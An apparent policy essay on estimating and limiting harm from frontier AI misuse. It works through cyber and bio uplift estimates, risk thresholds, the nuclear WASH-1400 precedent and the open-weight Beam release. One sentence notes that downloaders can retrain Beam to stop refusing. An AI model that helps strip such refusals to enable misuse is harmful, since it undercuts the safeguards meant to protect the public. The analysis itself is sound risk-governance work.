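An unvalidated estimate can still improve a decision if the alternative is worse. What a risk model has to provide depends on the decision.

| Decision | What the risk model would have to show |
|---|---|
| Whether to release an AI model | How much harm the release would add, given the AI that attackers already have |
| Which safeguards to choose | How much harm each safeguard would prevent for its cost |
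| Which tests to run | Which uncertain factor could change a decision |
| Where to set a risk threshold | What a given limit on harm would require of developers |

Ranking options requires the least accuracy from a risk model. If the ransomware baseline contains twice as many gangs as exist, every safeguard appears to prevent twice as much harm as it would, but the best one still ranks first. Deciding whether to release an AI model requires more accuracy, because a twofold error can move the estimated harm across the acceptable limit. That limit can't be derived from a risk model, since it depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

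### A limit on harm

A risk threshold is a level of expected or probable harm that someone judges unacceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer directly to the harm people want to avoid.

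The drawback is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, and a company that has to stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. If estimates became more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. Crossing a threshold need not stop a release. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes thresholds as points where a potential risk warrants closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

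OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm is too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, and criticises the lack of an explicit link between this definition and the company's capability thresholds.

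Righetti's epidemic model can illustrate the missing half. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, so each would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. If a regulator let AI add at most 0.1 percentage points (an invented limit) to the annual chance of such an epidemic, safeguards would have to remove the share of the added risk shown in the last column.

| Estimate | Without further AI help | With AI help | Added risk | Reduction needed |
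|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's main estimate | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.9 points | 89% |
| Medians of his six expert reviewers | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 points | 75% |
| Righetti's model with fewer would-be attackers | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.16 points | 38% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts expected a package of safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk. If that proportion applied here, the package would be just enough to meet the limit under the highest estimate. If the limit were 1 percentage point, no safeguards would be needed under any of the three estimates, so the decision depends on the limit as much as on the estimate.

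A regulator would also have to specify which figure to compare with the limit. For example, Righetti's central estimate with AI is well below 5% a year, but the upper end of his interval is 12.75%.

Righetti's dollar figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, even though the two look close. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths a year at about $100 billion, which is an average over many possible years, most of them without an epidemic. OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" describes the size of a disaster. At Righetti's value per life, about $8 million, an epidemic that killed 1 million people would cost about $8 trillion.

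A limit on harm can imply a capability threshold that is too fine to test. In Righetti's model, each percentage point added to science graduates' laboratory success raises the annual probability by about 0.03 points. The 0.1-point limit would therefore allow a gain in success of about 3 points if nothing else changed, but only about 1.6 if the other changes he assumes grew in proportion. A trial would need roughly 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gain and more than 2,000 for the smaller, while the Active Site trial had 153.

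### A common threshold for developers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the indirect approach to several companies at once. Its aim is a minimum threshold that outsiders could check and that any developer could make stricter. For cybercrime, it starts from an estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The paper divides this total among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much harm an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it online. For phishing, the calculation is:

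80 million attempts × 20% more attempts × 12% success × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion. The paper then multiplies this total by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the AI.

| Who can use the AI | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
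| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper uses a benchmark of $1 billion, a figure from California and New York laws on catastrophic AI risk. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The paper treats this as a target for auditors and doesn't assume that any existing safeguards meet it.

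The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges. The $1 billion in the Californian law applies to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small frauds and break-ins. The exposure factors are also the paper's assumptions and are not based on measurements. Together, they imply that vetting leaves about 0.5% of the added harm. If it left 2%, the total for vetted customers would be $1.4 billion, above the $1 billion reference figure.

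Two other assumptions affect the estimate in opposite directions. The paper counts only additional attempts and assumes existing attackers gain nothing. If existing attackers reached the same higher success rates, the total would rise from $68 billion to about $164 billion. It also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that use cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

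The paper takes its 60% success rate for attacks on large companies from a simulation. Multiplying the success rates for the separate steps from SaferAI's ransomware baseline gives 8.4%, which would cut the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to $2.5 billion. The paper presents the sevenfold gap as an open question.

### What triggers the safeguards?

The proposed capability threshold is completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. No AI model released before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

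The harm estimate doesn't explain why safeguards should begin at that point, because the same calculation gives $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the reference figure, even for an AI that never completes the simulation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accepts that its trigger would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed, because the trigger is based on the change from no completed attacks to some.

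The trigger also has a statistical flaw, because one lucky attempt can still set off the safeguards. The rule is meant to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But the paper uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%. A higher threshold, such as 2%, would avoid the problem by requiring at least two successes in ten.

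Even an imperfect common trigger would have made a difference in April 2026, because it would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, added safeguards and started a vetted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, but Anthropic's policy no longer contained a cyber threshold.

For biological misuse, the paper mainly identifies missing evidence. AI models already score near the maximum on some tests of planning knowledge, but further gains may add little risk if attackers still fail at the practical stages. No existing test meets all three criteria of covering the whole route to harm, being hard enough to measure progress, and being accepted across companies. The paper recommends asking experts how much AI helps at each practical stage. This is a modest but practical use of a risk model, because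 it identifies what to measure next without requiring an accurate estimate of total risk.

For AI that automates AI research, the paper proposes a threshold based on speed, which is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. It doesn't estimate the harm, since nothing comparable has happened before. Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.7 times the trend, by the paper's calculation. Because the threshold isn't based on a harm estimate, developers can apply it without agreeing on how much harm faster progress would cause, but they also can't use it to tell whether five times is too high.

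### The nuclear precedent

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was. Earlier estimates had varied widely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

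Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, known as WASH-1400, which appeared in 1975. His team began with possible faults, such as a broken pipe, and followed each through the safety systems that might work or fail. They estimated how often a system would fail by tracing its failure back to failures of its parts. SaferAI uses a similar method for cyberattacks. The team concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and the study's summary compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

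Critics attacked the comparisons, the gaps in the data, errors in the calculations and the limited peer review. A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the general method but could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low. It judged the stated error ranges far too narrow. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979), which had taken over regulation, accepted the panel's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the method where the data were adequate.

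The retreat was politically awkward. *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme broadcast that month, noted that the retreat came while the Carter administration was trying to promote nuclear power and speed up approvals of new plants.

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. WASH-1400 had estimated that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe.

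The method spread after the accident. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every operator to look for weaknesses in its own plant, and operators largely used the method to do so. The commission now combines the probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement, an approach it calls "risk-informed" regulation.

### Where AI differs

The analogy came up at the 2025 AI Action Summit, where experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of the meeting, reports doubts that similar limits would work for AI, because there are few past incidents and one AI system has many uses. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

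The objection is fair, but Rasmussen's team could find out how often valves, pumps and generators failed, even though they had no record of large reactor accidents. AI analysts can measure some steps in a similar way, such as how often an AI completes a simulated break-in, but they have no comparable data on how many people would attempt an attack. Criminals also adapt to new defences. And developers replace AI models within months, whereas reactors run for decades with much the same design.

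AI also lacks an obvious unit of exposure like aviation's flight-hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that limit permits one such failure every 20 years. If an AI service held a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would permit one every day. A limit per year avoids this problem, but regulators would then have to decide whether it applies to each AI model, each company or the whole industry.

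### What rules and developers require

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues point out that the code explicitly calls for risk modelling. It asks developers to model each systemic risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a verbal rating such as "moderate".

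The code therefore requires developers to reason about how harm could occur, but not to produce a yearly total like SaferAI's. Developers also define their own levels of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of capabilities. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not agree on what counts as the state of the art, so regulators may struggle to enforce that part of the requirement. California's law leaves even more to developers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the law penalizes a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.

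Those frameworks were still mostly qualitative in spring 2026. In its April policy, Anthropic asks for "a compelling argument" that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but does not specify how large an increase would be significant. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many AI models already cross its higher biological threshold if the wording is taken literally, and said it would probably revise the wording.

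*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that such practices often don't match established risk management, where an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risk. Agreeing on the limit first makes it harder to change once the estimate is known.

Some developers and researchers favour safety cases, which are structured arguments like the one in Clymer and colleagues' example. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models, because a safety case doesn't normally search for all the important routes to harm or estimate how likely and severe they are. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, as the uplift model does in that example.

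### The release of Beam

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an AI model that anyone can download. Before the release, the company ran a small uplift trial as one input to its assessment of biological risk. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 participants with no scientific background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

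| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, which accounts for most of the difference between the means. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither AI gives novices material help.

The trial gives limited support for that conclusion. Participants who scored zero with an AI can't have gained much from it, at least in five hours. But one non-zero score among ten people is compatible with anything from 0.3% to 45% of similar users making some progress. Every participant worked with an AI, so the trial can't show whether the person who scored 56 would have done well without Kimi K3.

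Beam's safety training complicates the comparison because its refusals may have held the participants back. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, a higher share than 11 of the 12 other AI models. It also scored 52% on a test of practical virology, where experts scored 21%. Anyone who downloads Beam can retrain it to stop refusing, so the participants' scores may understate what a modified copy could do.

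Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company based this rating on its judgement of the trial, knowledge tests, refusal tests and an outside assessment, and didn't estimate expected deaths. As in most developers' frameworks, comparing a new model with similar existing ones leaves out the risk that builds up over successive models. Ziosi and colleagues list inconsistent baselines for such comparisons among the field's unsolved problems.

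Beam's cyber rating shows how much the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Outside testers found that Beam completed none of their realistic multi-stage attacks, and Reflection AI also rated this risk "Limited". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that an AI that can't complete a simulated network attack still adds about $50 billion of harm a year. The paper doubles its estimates for AI that anyone can download, which would bring the figure to about $100 billion. It compares the AI with a world that has none, while Reflection AI compares Beam with models that criminals can already download. Reflection AI's comparison is more relevant to the decision to release Beam if those models really are equally useful to attackers. A government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models in general would find the comparison with no AI more useful.

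According to the published accounts, the delay to Astra, the safeguards for GPT-5.5 and the release of Beam were based on capability tests and judgement. None of these accounts attributes the decision to a causal model of yearly harm.

### False precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion is less precise than it looks, because the cybercrime total behind it could be a fifth as large or twice as large. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers for the same reason, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns developers not to use its values for release decisions without independent validation.

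Rough numbers can still settle a question if the margin is wide enough. Even with the lowest figure for global cybercrime, public access to an AI like Mythos Preview would add an estimated $13.6 billion in harm a year, far above the paper's $1 billion reference. With the central figure, the added attacks would have to be about 70 times fewer to reverse the result, with phishing attempts rising by 0.3% instead of 20%. The estimate for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, so a threefold error would be enough to reverse that result. The estimates can therefore be good enough for a decision about public access but too rough for one about vetted customers. However, the $1 billion reference comes from a legal definition of a single catastrophe, which makes it a poor limit for a year's worth of small frauds, even when the margin is wide.

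Describing a risk in words instead of numbers leaves the uncertainty in place. Two people can both call a risk "limited" when one means a 1 in 1,000 chance and the other means 1 in 100,000.

### Choosing assumptions to suit the outcome

The incentive that Koessler and colleagues describe is hard to police because such a wide range of estimates is consistent with the evidence. SaferAI's ransomware baseline has ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang and $0.8 million of damage per success. An analyst who wanted a lower total could choose five gangs, 130 attempts and $0.55 million. All three values are well within SaferAI's ranges, but they reduce the estimate of yearly harm from $102 million to $23 million.

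Capability tests have the same weakness, since a developer can get a reassuring score by testing half-heartedly. A published risk model at least lets critics see each assumption and recalculate the total. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. But an auditor would struggle to reject the lower ransomware figures, because no data rule them out. Having one independent panel choose the common inputs, such as the number of gangs, for every developer would help more. Companies would then compete under the same assumptions, even if some were wrong.

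WASH-1400 is a warning here too, because an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power commissioned it and limited peer review left errors for critics to find after publication. The later review restored some trust because its panel was free to criticise the calculations and the regulator publicly accepted the panel's findings.

### Who decides how much harm is acceptable?

Participants in the OECD meeting said that thresholds answer the question "how safe is safe enough?", which no measurement can settle. They warned that a numerical limit can make a value judgement look like a technical finding. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, while the meeting's participants also wanted developers, civil society and the public to take part.

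Supporters of explicit limits can reply that the value judgements exist anyway, and numbers make them easier to see. Several definitions of catastrophe pair a number of deaths with an amount of money. If we assume the two are equally serious, and count serious injuries as deaths where a definition includes them, each definition implies a price for a life.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Implied value per life |
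|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's law | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, taking the lowest plausible reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

The tenfold spread may be accidental, since the drafters may never have compared the two halves of the definitions. A regulator using the definitions to limit expected harm would have to choose a rate and defend it.

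Even an agreed rate would not show who bears the risk. Two AI models that each add 100 expected deaths a year have the same total, but one may mainly endanger its paying customers while the other may mainly endanger people who have never used it.
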